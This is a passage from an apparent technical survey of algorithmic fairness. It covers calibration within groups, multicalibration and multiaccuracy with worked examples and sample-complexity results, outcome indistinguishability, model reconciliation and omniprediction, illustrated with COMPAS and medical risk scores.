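If a fair predictor leads to an unjust result, the best remedy may be to change something other than the predictor. Hedden compares this to a charge for driving in a city at rush hour, which reduces traffic but costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. The government could keep the charge simple and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, a court could keep accurate risk scores but change what it does with them, and a legislature could address the causes of different base rates. But the company that sells a score often controls neither how it is used nor what causes the base rates to differ. Hedden accepts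 that it may then be right to alter or abandon even a fair predictor.

Petersen and colleagues also distinguish fair scores from fair decisions. They consider scores fair if calibration and discrimination are similar across groups, but show that using such scores to distribute scarce resources can be unfair. In the previous section's example of such scores, half the first group had a risk of 0.4 and half 0.9, while half the second group had a risk of 0.1 and half 0.6.

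Suppose that the scores predict the risk of a disease, each group has 100 people, and a prevention programme has 50 places. If the people with the highest scores get the places, all of them go to the first group, although 35 of the 100 people who would become ill are in the second group. Reserving 35% of the places for the second group would match its share of the cases, but the programme would reach about 40 of the people who would become ill instead of 45. The scores cannot determine whether that is worth it, because the answer depends on the purpose of the programme.

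Much of the disagreement about statistical criteria is about who owes fairness to whom. Huq, a legal scholar whom Hellman discusses, would judge a criminal justice algorithm by its effects on a minority as a whole, including members it protects from crime. Hellman objects that benefits to other members of a group do not make up for unfair treatment of the people scored.

### Whether calibration within groups is necessary or sufficient

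Calibration within groups is not sufficient for fairness. The redlining bank's scores were calibrated but still discriminatory, and Corbett-Davies and Goel note that broad risk categories allow another form of discrimination. Suppose an agency's "high risk" label covers equal numbers of people with risks of 0.5 and 0.9 in one group, but only people with a risk of 0.7 in another. The average risk among people with the label is 0.7 in both groups, so the label is calibrated. Yet if the second group also has members with a risk of 0.6, they avoid the label while members of the first group with a risk of 0.5 receive it.

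Whether fairness requires calibration within groups depends on how people use the scores. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who detained everyone with a score of at least 7 would apply a double standard, detaining women who scored 7 and releasing equally risky men who scored 5. But a judge who knows about the difference can adjust for it, and Corbett-Davies and Goel report that some judges do. Their decisions can then be fair even though the scores are not calibrated within groups.

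Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that we do not think a lack of calibration implies unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Loi and Heitz (2022) conclude in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that violating calibration is discriminatory in some uses but not in others. Hellman's example of an exam that measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's supports this view, because to judge whether the exam is unfair to men, we need to know whether their grades tend to be too low, too high, or too low as often as too high.

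The strongest defensible requirement is therefore that, if users take scores at face value and apply one cut-off to everyone, the scores should be calibrated within the groups that the decisions affect. The importance of error rates also depends on how the scores are used. If a high score leads to detention, a false positive takes away someone's freedom, and a higher false positive rate in one group is a good reason to examine the data and the cut-off. If the same score leads to an offer of help with housing, a false positive may benefit the person who receives it, and people wrongly given low scores have the most reason to complain.

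## Multicalibration: calibration over many overlapping groups

A decision usually affects many overlapping groups, and recalibrating the scores separately for each one does not work. In Hu's example, Emily would get a score of 67.5% as a woman and 80% as a 20-year-old, but she can have only one. To solve this problem, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires a single set of predictions to be calibrated in every group of a large collection, even if the groups overlap.

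### Two conditions on a group class

The group class C is the collection of groups that the guarantee has to cover. Each group has a function c(X) that equals 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. A model f is multiaccurate if, for every group in the class,

E[c(X)(Y − f(X))] ≈ 0,

so the average prediction in each group matches the average outcome. It is multicalibrated if the same holds at each prediction v:

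E[c(X)(Y − v) | f(X) = v] ≈ 0.

Multicalibration implies multiaccuracy, but not the reverse. Suppose everyone in a group has a true risk of 0.5, and a model predicts 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest. The average prediction is right, so the model is accurate for the group as a whole, but it gives different predictions to people with the same risk. Multicalibration rules this out, because only half of the people with a prediction of 1 have the outcome.

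The groups need not be defined by race, sex or any other legally protected characteristic. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose including every sufficiently large group that a simple computation can pick out from the available data, such as a small decision tree or a combination of up to four attributes. One such combination is women over 60 with diabetes who live in a rural area. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 87,440 combinations of one to four of them.

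Only a perfect model could be calibrated in every possible group, so multicalibration covers just the groups that a developer could have identified in advance with a simple rule.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so the company would mislead Ashkenazi Jews if it lowered their predicted risk to equalise error rates. But it also should not rely on ancestry alone. Multicalibration requires it to look for differences in risk within both populations, even if one ends up with a higher false positive rate.

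### The algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly finds a group whose predictions are wrong on average and corrects them:

1. Start with a prediction of 0.5 for everyone.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals, called prediction levels.
3. For each group and each level, take the members of the group whose current prediction is at that level. Skip the set if it is very small. Otherwise, estimate its average residual.
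4. If the average residual is further from zero than a chosen tolerance α, add it to the prediction of everyone in the set. Cut off any prediction that would fall below 0 or rise above 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no set needs correcting. Then replace all the predictions at each level with their average.

The result is a starting prediction and a list of corrections. To score a new person, the model goes through the list in order and applies each correction whose group includes the person and whose level matches the person's current prediction.

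Each correction lowers the squared error. Suppose that a set makes up a share w of the population and has an average residual r. After adding r to each prediction, the mean squared error within the set is

E[(Y − f − r)²] = E[(Y − f)²] − 2r × r + r² = E[(Y − f)²] − r².

The Brier score for the whole population therefore falls by w × r². Limiting predictions to the range from 0 to 1 may lower the score further and can't raise it, because every outcome is 0 or 1.

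This also shows that the process must end. The Brier score starts at 0.25 and cannot fall below zero. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the algorithm skips sets with less than 1% of the population, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025, so the algorithm makes at most 10,000 corrections. This limit does not depend on the number of groups.

The calculation assumes that the average residuals are exact, but a developer has to estimate them from a sample. Each correction changes which people share a prediction level, and so which sets the algorithm checks next. If the algorithm uses the same data throughout, it may start to correct errors that exist only in that sample. Collecting new data for every correction would be expensive. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limit what the algorithm learns from the sample. It submits the average prediction for a set and receives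 an estimate of the true rate only if the two are far apart. Random noise added to the answers limits the influence of any single record, so the corrections are more likely to hold for new people.

### A worked example

Suppose a population has two overlapping groups, A and B, that divide it into four equal cells. The outcome rate is 0.2 for people in neither group, 0.4 for people in only one, and 0.8 for people in both. The group class contains A, B, everyone outside A, and everyone outside B. To keep the example simple, we start every prediction at the base rate, 0.45, and correct the group averages before the individual prediction levels.

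| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | |
| Start | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.248 |
| Add 0.15 in A | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.236 |
| Subtract 0.15 outside A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.225 |
| Add 0.15 in B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.214 |
| Subtract 0.15 outside B | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.203 |
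| Correct each prediction level | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

The starting predictions are perfectly calibrated overall, but they are too low in A, where the rate is (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6. The first four corrections make the predictions multiaccurate. In A, for example, the average prediction is now (0.45 + 0.75)/2 = 0.6. Every individual prediction is still off by 0.05, but the errors in the two halves of each group cancel.

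These errors show up when we check each prediction level separately. People with a prediction of 0.15 have a true rate of 0.2, those with 0.45 have a rate of 0.4, and those with 0.75 have a rate of 0.8. Replacing the three predictions with these rates reduces the Brier score to 0.2, the lowest possible value given the information in the two groups.

The multiaccurate predictions in the example start at 0.15 and add 0.30 for membership in A and 0.30 for membership in B. Ordinary linear regression would give the same formula. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, explain that a model of this kind has the smallest possible squared error exactly when its residuals average zero in every group, which is the definition of multiaccuracy. The formula fails here because belonging to both groups raises the risk by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

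Multiaccuracy is therefore relatively easy to achieve, but as the model that predicted only 0 and 1 showed, it allows overconfidence within groups. Gopalan and colleagues show that one more condition for each group prevents this:

E[c(X) f(X)(Y − f(X))] ≈ 0.

If Q is a person's true risk, the condition means that c(X) f(X) Q and c(X) f(X)² have about the same average. The average of c(X)(Q − f(X))² cannot be negative, so expanding the square shows that the average of f(X)² in the group cannot be noticeably larger than the average of Q². Since multiaccuracy already makes the average prediction match the average risk, the predictions cannot be noticeably more spread out than the true risks. The overconfident model violates the condition because its average squared prediction is 0.5, while the average squared risk is 0.25.

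This is the second level of a hierarchy that runs from multiaccuracy towards full multicalibration. The intermediate levels are most useful when there are more than two possible outcomes, because the data needed grow exponentially with the number of outcomes for full multicalibration but only polynomially for a fixed level.

### Why accuracy does not suffer

A developer can also start from an existing model instead of a constant. To protect that model's accuracy, the developer adds groups of people who received similar predictions from it to the class. Suppose the old model predicted u for some set of people and the new one predicts v. If the new predictions are calibrated in that set, the outcome rate there is v, so the old model's mean squared error on the set was higher by exactly (u − v)². Any change to the predictions therefore reduces the error, and larger changes reduce it more.

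With approximate calibration, this is only approximately true. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the mean squared error can exceed that of the best model in a chosen collection by at most 6α, where α is the calibration tolerance. This guarantee is loose. With α = 0.01, it allows an increase of 0.06, more than the whole improvement in the worked example. But it shows that multicalibration, unlike equal error rates, has no built-in conflict with accuracy.

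### Why searching a rich class is hard

Most of the algorithm's computation goes into finding a group that needs correcting. With 87,440 groups, a computer can check them all. But if the data contain 100 yes-or-no attributes and the groups can combine any number of them, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ groups.

A faster search has to solve a problem called weak agnostic learning. Given cases with labels between −1 and 1, if some rule in a given class correlates strongly enough with the labels, the task is to find a rule that also correlates with them. "Agnostic" means no rule in the class has to be fully correct, and "weak" means the rule found may correlate less strongly than the best one.

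In the worked example, the initial residuals average 0.15 in A and −0.15 outside it. A learner that receives the residuals as labels could return the rule "1 in A, −1 outside A". Adding 0.15 times this rule to the predictions makes the first two corrections in one step. The rule doesn't have to describe a group in the class, because any rule that correlates with the residuals can lower the squared error.

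Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the reverse, that an efficient method for multicalibration can be used for weak agnostic learning. The learner trains a multicalibrated model on the labels and checks whether each prediction is above or below the midpoint. Multicalibration is therefore about as hard as weak agnostic learning, which researchers believe is very hard for many rich classes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time for the hardest classes must grow as some power of the number of groups. In practice, developers can use ordinary learning methods to search for miscalibrated groups, but finding none doesn't prove that every group is calibrated.

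*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) proved that a multiaccurate model can be useless for weak agnostic learning, however its predictions are adjusted afterwards. This suggested that multiaccuracy might be an easier goal that avoids this problem. An example adapted from *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows why a multiaccurate model can be useless for such learning. Suppose each case consists of three tosses of a fair coin, and the outcome is 1 if the third toss is heads. The group class contains only groups based on the total number of heads.

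| Prediction | Multiaccurate | Calibrated overall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the first toss is heads, otherwise 0 | Yes | No | 0.50 |
| 0.5 for every case | No | Yes | 0.25 |
| Number of heads divided by three | Yes | Yes | 0.17 |

The first model is multiaccurate because the first and third tosses are equally likely to be heads in each group. Among cases with two heads, for example, both the average prediction and the outcome rate are 2/3. But the first toss contains no information about the third, so recalibrating the model turns every prediction into 0.5. The recalibrated model is no longer multiaccurate, because the outcome rate among cases with two heads is still 2/3. The third model is both calibrated and multiaccurate, and it has the lowest Brier score.

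*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* proves that a model that is both multiaccurate and calibrated overall can do about as well as the best rule in the class, not just better than chance. This combination, called calibrated multiaccuracy, can replace full multicalibration in several applications.

Casacuberta and colleagues then showed that multiaccuracy is no easier to compute than agnostic learning. Although a single multiaccurate model may be useless, a method that produces such models for any set of labels can be used to solve agnostic learning. Their procedure calls this method repeatedly, changing the labels each time based on the earlier answers, and combines the models so that their random parts cancel. The number of calls grows only polynomially with the required accuracy, so an efficient method for multiaccuracy would also solve agnostic learning efficiently.

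### What the guarantee leaves open

Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the groups in the class. Suppose that in the population with groups A and B, the outcome rate were 0.2 among people in neither group or in both, and 0.6 among those in exactly one. The rate would then be 0.4 in A, in B and outside each of them. Predicting 0.4 for everyone would be perfectly multicalibrated for these groups, but every prediction would differ from the person's true rate by 0.2. Adding the people in both A and B to the class as a group would reveal the error. Similarly, in the coin example, the third toss determines the outcome, but predicting the number of heads divided by three is still multicalibrated because no group in the class depends on the order of the tosses.

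A richer class reduces this problem, but only if the data contain the necessary information. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that if the only recorded attribute is membership in a disadvantaged group, no algorithm can tell which of the group's members are qualified.

Very small groups are also unprotected. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' theorems apply only to groups above a minimum size. Later papers often drop the minimum and instead multiply each group's calibration error by its share of the population. A group with 5% of the population and an ECE of 0.2 then has a weighted error of only 0.01. An auditor therefore needs to know how large the groups of interest are to interpret a multicalibration error of 0.01.

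### How much data multicalibration needs

Predicting the base rate for everyone is enough for overall calibration, and estimating that rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration with a weighted error of ε takes about 1/ε³ cases if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. This settled a question open since Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration. Their algorithm needs about 1/ε⁷ cases when error is measured the same way.

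The exponent comes from two sources of error, rounding and chance. If a model uses m different predictions, rounding the true risks to them causes an error of about 1/m, so an error of ε requires about 1/ε predictions. With n cases, each prediction applies to about n/m of them, and its observed outcome rate is typically off by √(m/n) due to chance. Keeping this below ε requires n to be about m/ε², which is about 1/ε³ because m is about 1/ε.

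A model could use fewer distinct predictions if the group class allowed it, just as a constant prediction is enough for overall calibration. The proof therefore constructs a case that rules this out. The true risk rises in about 1/ε small steps, and a modest number of groups is enough to detect any prediction far from the true risk. The model therefore has to learn the risk at each step to within about ε, which again takes 1/ε² cases each.

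Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, found that multiaccuracy combined with overall calibration falls between the two, at about 1/ε^2.5.

| Requirement | Cases needed | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall calibration | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 |
| Multiaccuracy and overall calibration | 1/ε^2.5 | 316 | 100,000 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

These numbers leave out constant and logarithmic factors, which could be large, so they aren't suitable for choosing a sample size. They also describe the hardest cases, and a real population may need far less data. They do show that halving the error takes about four times as much data for overall calibration and eight times as much for multicalibration.

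The number of groups has little effect on how much data multicalibration needs. Lu and colleagues give the full rate as log|C|/ε² + 1/ε³, where |C| is the number of groups and ε is the error. For 87,440 groups and an error of 0.01, the first term is about 114,000 and the second is 1,000,000. For the 5 × 10⁴⁷ groups from 100 attributes, the first term rises to about 1,100,000. With this many groups, computing time is likely to be a problem long before the amount of data is.

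With a small, fixed number of groups, the developer can use a simpler method and predict the observed outcome rate in each cell formed by the groups, as in the worked example with four cells. This requires about 1/ε² cases times the number of cells. Five overlapping groups can form 32 cells, which would require about 320,000 cases for an error of 0.01. Ten groups can form 1,024 cells, which would require about 10 million cases, more than the general method.

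Until mid-2026, the methods that achieved the 1/ε³ rate produced randomised models, which can give different scores to two identical people. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, showed that the rate does not require randomisation. In their example of why randomness is hard to remove, two types of case are equally common, and one never has the outcome while the other always does. A model predicts 1/3 for the first type two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, with the probabilities reversed for the second type. This model is perfectly calibrated, but fixing one of those two predictions for each type gives an ECE of at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth solve this by estimating the outcome rate for types that appear often in the data and keeping the random predictions close to it. Fixing the predictions then adds little calibration error, and identical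 people get the same score. For calibrated multiaccuracy, however, Lu and colleagues proved that randomised models can need less data than fixed ones.

### Forecasting one case at a time

A weather forecaster has to make each forecast before seeing the outcome, and past data may be a poor guide to the future. Researchers study the hardest version, in which an adversary may choose the outcomes. They add up the calibration error over T forecasts. For example, a total of 10,000 over a million forecasts is an average error of 0.01.

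*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the total multicalibration error over T forecasts must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Existing algorithms achieve this rate. Reaching an average error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε³ forecasts, the same exponent as for learning from a fixed sample.

Even if a forecaster knows and honestly reports the true chance of rain each day, errors accumulate because the number of rainy days differs from its expected value by chance. A forecaster judged only on overall calibration can sometimes do better by shifting later forecasts to offset earlier errors. The proof prevents this by using three groups of forecasts: those clearly above the true chance, those clearly below it, and those close to it. Shifted forecasts then build up errors in one of the first two groups, where nothing cancels them, while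 honest forecasts build up random errors in the third.

These three groups depend on the forecasts. If groups can depend only on information available beforehand, such as the season, a fixed number of them does not lead to the higher rate, because the forecaster can run a separate calibration method for each combination of groups. But the higher rate returns if the number of groups grows slowly with T.

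Multicalibration is therefore provably harder than overall calibration in this setting, but nobody knows by how much. The best known method for overall calibration lowers the exponent in T^(2/3) only very slightly, and the best known lower bound is about T^0.544. For a million forecasts, ignoring constants, the difference could range from almost nothing to a factor of about five.

### Learning and checking with ordinary training software

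The methods that need the least data go through every group in the class, which is impossible for very large classes. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, studied learners that instead use an optimisation procedure, which takes a set of cases with positive or negative weights and returns the group that fits them best. The procedure is an idealised version of what ordinary training software does.

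The amount of data then depends on the class's VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of cases that its groups can divide in every possible way. Okoroafor gives an algorithm that needs about d/ε³ cases, compared with 1/ε³ + d/ε² for a learner that can search the whole class. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, those are about 100,000 and 11,000 cases, again ignoring constants. If d is at least about 1/ε, no learner that makes a reasonable number of calls to the procedure can manage with substantially less data than Okoroafor's algorithm.

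Okoroafor also proves that checking a finished model can be harder than training one. A group's multicalibration error is the sum of the absolute values of its errors at all prediction levels. To find the worst group, an auditor has to consider every combination of overestimates and underestimates across the levels. The optimisation procedure can search each of the 1,024 combinations for 10 levels, but 100 levels have about 10³⁰, which is too many to search. For some classes, even approximating the error is NP-hard, so an efficient method almost certainly does not exist, although the same procedure can train a multicalibrated model efficiently.

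A faster check needs fewer than four calls per level, but its estimate can be wrong by a factor of up to the square root of the number of levels (about 3 for 10 levels and 10 for 100), plus a small sampling error. A regulator or hospital can therefore check somebody else's model more easily if the model uses only a few distinct predictions.

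## Outcome indistinguishability and the meaning of an individual's probability

A multicalibrated model is right on average in many groups, but its users make decisions about individuals. Suppose it gives a defendant a 30% risk of reoffending. The defendant will either reoffend or not, and both outcomes are compatible with 30%. Unlike Hedden's coins, which were labeled with their true chance of heads, people have no labels giving their true risk, and nobody can release the same person a hundred times to see how often they reoffend. So it is unclear what would make 30% correct for this defendant.

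### The reference class problem

A 30% risk of reoffending could mean that 30% of similar people reoffend but, as Emily's case showed, that rate depends on which people count as similar. Comparing a person only with people who match them on everything known does not solve this problem, because too few people match. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives the example of a life insurer that would be unable to estimate a customer called Alice's chance of dying within a year this way.

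The same problem arises when two models fit the data equally well. The table shows four groups of 100 defendants. One model uses only the defendants' age, and the other uses only their criminal record.

| Defendants | Share who reoffend | Prediction from age | Prediction from record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, earlier arrests | 70% | 55% | 55% |
| Under 30, no earlier arrests | 40% | 55% | 25% |
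| 30 or over, earlier arrests | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| 30 or over, no earlier arrests | 10% | 25% | 25% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated overall and have a Brier score of 0.218, but their predictions differ by 30 percentage points for half the defendants. A judge using a 50% cut-off would detain a 25-year-old with no earlier arrests under one model and release the same person under the other. A model that used both attributes would be better here, but with hundreds of attributes, most combinations occur too rarely to measure their outcome rates.

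Such disagreements are common. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, cite research on credit default, rearrest and medical diagnosis in which nearly optimal models often differed by 20 to 40 points on the same person. In medicine, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* cites a review that found 363 models of cardiovascular risk. UK guidelines recommend using one of them, QRISK2, to decide whether to prescribe a statin, with a threshold of 10%. Choosing one model gives each patient a single number, but it doesn't show that the number is correct.

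### Telling simulated outcomes from real ones

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, don't try to find a person's true probability. They ask instead whether anyone could refute the model by observing outcomes. For each person X, the model f can generate a simulated outcome Ỹ, which is 1 with probability f(X). A distinguisher is a test that receives a person together with either the real outcome Y or the simulated one, and accepts or rejects the pair. The model satisfies outcome indistinguishability if every test A in a chosen family accepts real and simulated outcomes about equally often:

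|Pr[A(X, Y) = 1] − Pr[A(X, Ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where 1 means that the test accepts and ε is a small tolerance.

One test of the model that uses age accepts defendants who are under 30, have earlier arrests and reoffend. With real outcomes, it accepts 0.25 × 0.70 = 17.5% of all defendants. With simulated outcomes, it accepts 0.25 × 0.55 = 13.75%. The difference is 3.75 percentage points, so the test refutes the model if ε is 0.01. A test that accepts everyone under 30 who reoffends doesn't refute the model, because it accepts 27.5% of defendants with both real and simulated outcomes.

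The definition applies even if the world is not random. Suppose half the population is certain to have the outcome and the other half is certain not to, but no efficient computation can tell the two halves apart. Predicting 0.5 for everyone then passes every efficient test, although each person's true probability is 0 or 1.

If the family contains every possible test, only the true probabilities pass perfectly. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, note that the largest difference any test can find then equals the average distance between the predictions and the true probabilities. A smaller family can require less data and lets developers focus on serious errors. For example, a self-driving car that overlooks a parked vehicle is more dangerous than one that overlooks leaves on the road. With well-chosen tests,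 a model with an average error of 0.2 can be preferable to one with an average error of 0.1 when the largest difference the tests find is 0.01 for the first model and 0.1 for the second.

### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a model of five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with either real or simulated outcomes, and the test becomes harder to pass as the board learns more about the model.

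| Level | What the board can use | Corresponding condition |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The patient's file and an outcome | Multiaccuracy |
| Sample access | The same, plus the model's prediction for that patient | Multicalibration |
| Oracle access | The same, plus predictions for any other patients the board asks about | Stronger than multicalibration |
| Code access | The same, plus the model's full program | Strongest |

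The first level corresponds to multiaccuracy. If a test accepts the members of a group c whose outcome is 1, its acceptance rates for real and simulated outcomes differ by E[c(X)(Y − f(X))], which multiaccuracy requires to be close to zero. In the example, the difference is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. Conversely, every test defines two groups, the people it accepts if their outcome is 1 and the people it accepts if their outcome is 0. If the average prediction is right in both groups, the test accepts real and simulated outcomes at the same rate.

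With sample access, a test can also select people by their prediction, so the same argument gives the condition for multicalibration. For example, the overconfident model from the previous section predicted 1 for half of a group and 0 for the rest, although everyone's true risk was 0.5. If the board sees only the files and cannot tell the two halves apart from them, the simulated outcomes look like real ones. If it also sees the predictions, it can distinguish the two kinds of outcomes, because simulated outcomes always match the predictions and real outcomes match only half the time.

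For the first two levels, Dwork and colleagues show that a model of moderate size always exists, however complicated the process behind the real outcomes. Its size is proportional to the size of the tests and to 1/ε². The models they construct for oracle access can grow exponentially in 1/ε², and those for code access grow doubly exponentially.

They also prove that some of this computation is unavoidable, under assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. One assumption is that the time needed to count cliques of k points in a network of d points must grow roughly as d to a power proportional to k. A clique is a set of points that are all connected to each other. If so, for some outcomes and oracle-access tests, no model much faster than this can pass with a tolerance of 1/(100k). The tests themselves take only about d³ steps, whatever k is.

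The other, milder assumption is that some problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory cannot be solved quickly, even with random choices (BPP ≠ PSPACE). It leads to a weaker result. There are still quick tests that no quick model can pass, but the tolerance shrinks as the problem grows, and generating the real outcomes may take exponential time.

Both proofs use a series of increasingly hard problems. The board checks the model's answer to one problem by asking it for answers to easier ones, so the board never has to solve the hard problem itself. A model that passes every check must be able to solve the hardest problem in the series.

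Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores used in court should at least be able to query the model, because query access allows much stronger tests than past predictions alone, for the same computing power. But the proofs rely on specially constructed outcomes, so they provide little evidence about how hard it is to build an ordinary risk score that passes such tests.

### When two models disagree

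Nobody can check a prediction about one person directly, but two models that disagree about many people can't both be right on average. Roth and colleagues turn this into a procedure called Reconcile:

1. Choose a gap ε that counts as a disagreement, and a share α of the population below which remaining disagreements are acceptable.
2. Find everyone on whom the models differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than α of the population.
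3. Divide these people into those for whom the first model's prediction is higher and those for whom the second model's is.
4. In each set, compare both models' average predictions with the outcome rate, using data that trained neither model.
5. Find the largest error, measured as the squared error times the share of the population in the set. Shift that model's predictions in that set to match the outcome rate, then return to step 2.

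With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the models in the table disagree about defendants under 30 without earlier arrests and older defendants with earlier arrests. Each model is off by 15 points in both sets, so the choice of which to correct is arbitrary. If the procedure corrects the model that uses age, that model's predictions become 40% in both sets. The remaining gap of 15 points between the models is below ε, so the procedure stops after two corrections. The corrected model's Brier score falls from 0.218 to 0.206.

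Every correction must improve a model by a minimum amount. The larger of the two sets contains at least α/2 of the population, and the two models' average predictions there differ by more than ε, so at least one model's average is off by ε/2 or more. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8. The full procedure rounds its corrections, which halves the guaranteed improvement. The number of corrections is therefore at most 16/(αε²) times the sum of the two Brier scores, or 3,480 in the example.

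The procedure needs about 1/(α³ε²) cases, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. In the example, that is 200,000 cases, compared with 500 for estimating the outcome rate in a single group of size α. The number of cases the procedure needs does not depend on how complex the models are or how much information they use about each person.

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested Reconcile on five datasets, including the COMPAS records, with the same values of α and ε. It finished within seven rounds in all 4,517 runs, although the theoretical limit was never below 344. Disagreement fell to zero in nearly all cases. When they combined more than two models, the result depended on the order. On one income dataset, the final Brier score was 0.146 in one order and 0.155 in another, so the reconciled prediction can still be partly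 arbitrary.

Behzad and colleagues also prove that if one model is accurate for a minority group, reconciling it with a worse model approximately preserves that accuracy. But the proof requires the group to make up at least √(4ε + 3α) of the population. With the values in their experiments, this minimum is 97%, so the guarantee does not cover any minority. Even if ε and α were both 0.01, the group would have to make up at least 26% of the population.

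The models may still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues suggest giving these people extra attention from experts, or using whichever prediction is more favourable to them. An organisation could manage this because there would be few such people. However, the guarantee does not rule out that they all belong to the same small group.

### Why an unrefuted model may still be wrong

The two models in the table both predict 55% for people under 30 with earlier arrests, although 70% of them reoffend. Reconcile never checks this group because the models agree about it. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure guarantees that models will agree, but not that they will be right. They point out that the same kind of data would result whether every day had a 50% chance of rain or a random half of days were certain in advance to be rainy. Dwork and colleagues also acknowledge that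 a developer can learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect.

Höltgen and Williamson go further and argue that true probabilities do not exist in social settings. Suppose only three people in a population share an unusually favourable credit profile, and two of them default. It would be strange to call 2/3 the true risk for this profile, since one more person could change that fraction considerably. The choice of population matters too. In the four largest US states, they trained income-prediction models on either one year of data or four. Around 10% of the predictions changed by at least 10%, although the models' accuracy hardly changed.

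They criticise Reconcile and multicalibration for assuming that developers can keep drawing people from the same fixed distribution. In practice, the people a model scores are not the people in its training data. Roth and colleagues partly answer such objections. Their procedure works even if every true probability is 0 or 1, and if the data leave out something important about a person, developers can add it without weakening the guarantees. Neither point helps if the population itself changes.

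Yet Höltgen and Williamson also prove that standard learning guarantees hold almost unchanged for a finite population in which nobody is drawn twice. So people can still use disagreements to find errors, although the objection weakens the claim that repeated corrections bring a model closer to each person's true risk.

Hu's objection to calibration within groups also applies to multicalibration, because covering more groups does not settle which group is the right one for a given person. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not a problem, because probabilities are constructed. If so, 30% can be a good prediction for a particular purpose and population without being a fact about the defendant.

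Outcome indistinguishability is compatible with either view, because it requires only that the model pass the chosen tests. It also lets the defendant challenge the score by finding a group for which the predictions are wrong on average or by proposing a model that predicts better. Roth and colleagues show that one fixed dataset can be enough to judge a very large number of such challenges.

### What decision-makers gain

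Many users care more about whether a 30% prediction leads to good decisions than about whether 30% is the true risk. The same mistake is worse for some users than for others, so developers have traditionally trained a separate model for each loss function, the formula for how bad each mistake is.

An omnipredictor is a single model f that serves many loss functions. *Omnipredictors* (2021) requires that for each loss function ℓ in some family, there is a simple rule k that turns predictions into actions, such that

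E[ℓ(Y, k(f(X)))] ≤ min E[ℓ(Y, c(X))] + ε,

where the minimum is over all decision rules c in a chosen class. Acting on the predictions is then almost as good as using the best rule in the class, even if somebody picked that rule specifically for this loss. In the umbrella example, k is the rule "carry it if the chance of rain is at least 10%".

The first efficient construction used multicalibration, but *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) notes that this requires a lot of data. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found a more direct route through simulated outcomes. If outcomes really came from the model's probabilities, acting on its predictions would be the best anyone could do. So if the losses are about the same with real outcomes, acting on the predictions is nearly optimal in reality too. Their condition,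 loss outcome indistinguishability, uses tests that measure

ℓ(Y, c(X)) − ℓ(Y, k(f(X))),

the extra loss from following a competing rule c instead of the model. The average must be about the same for real and simulated outcomes.

Two simpler conditions are enough. First, the average loss from acting on the predictions must match the loss the predictions imply, which is the "no surprises" property of calibration. Second, the average loss of each competing rule must match the loss the predictions imply for that rule, which is a form of multiaccuracy. Calibrated multiaccuracy is therefore sufficient for several common loss functions, including those used in linear and logistic regression.

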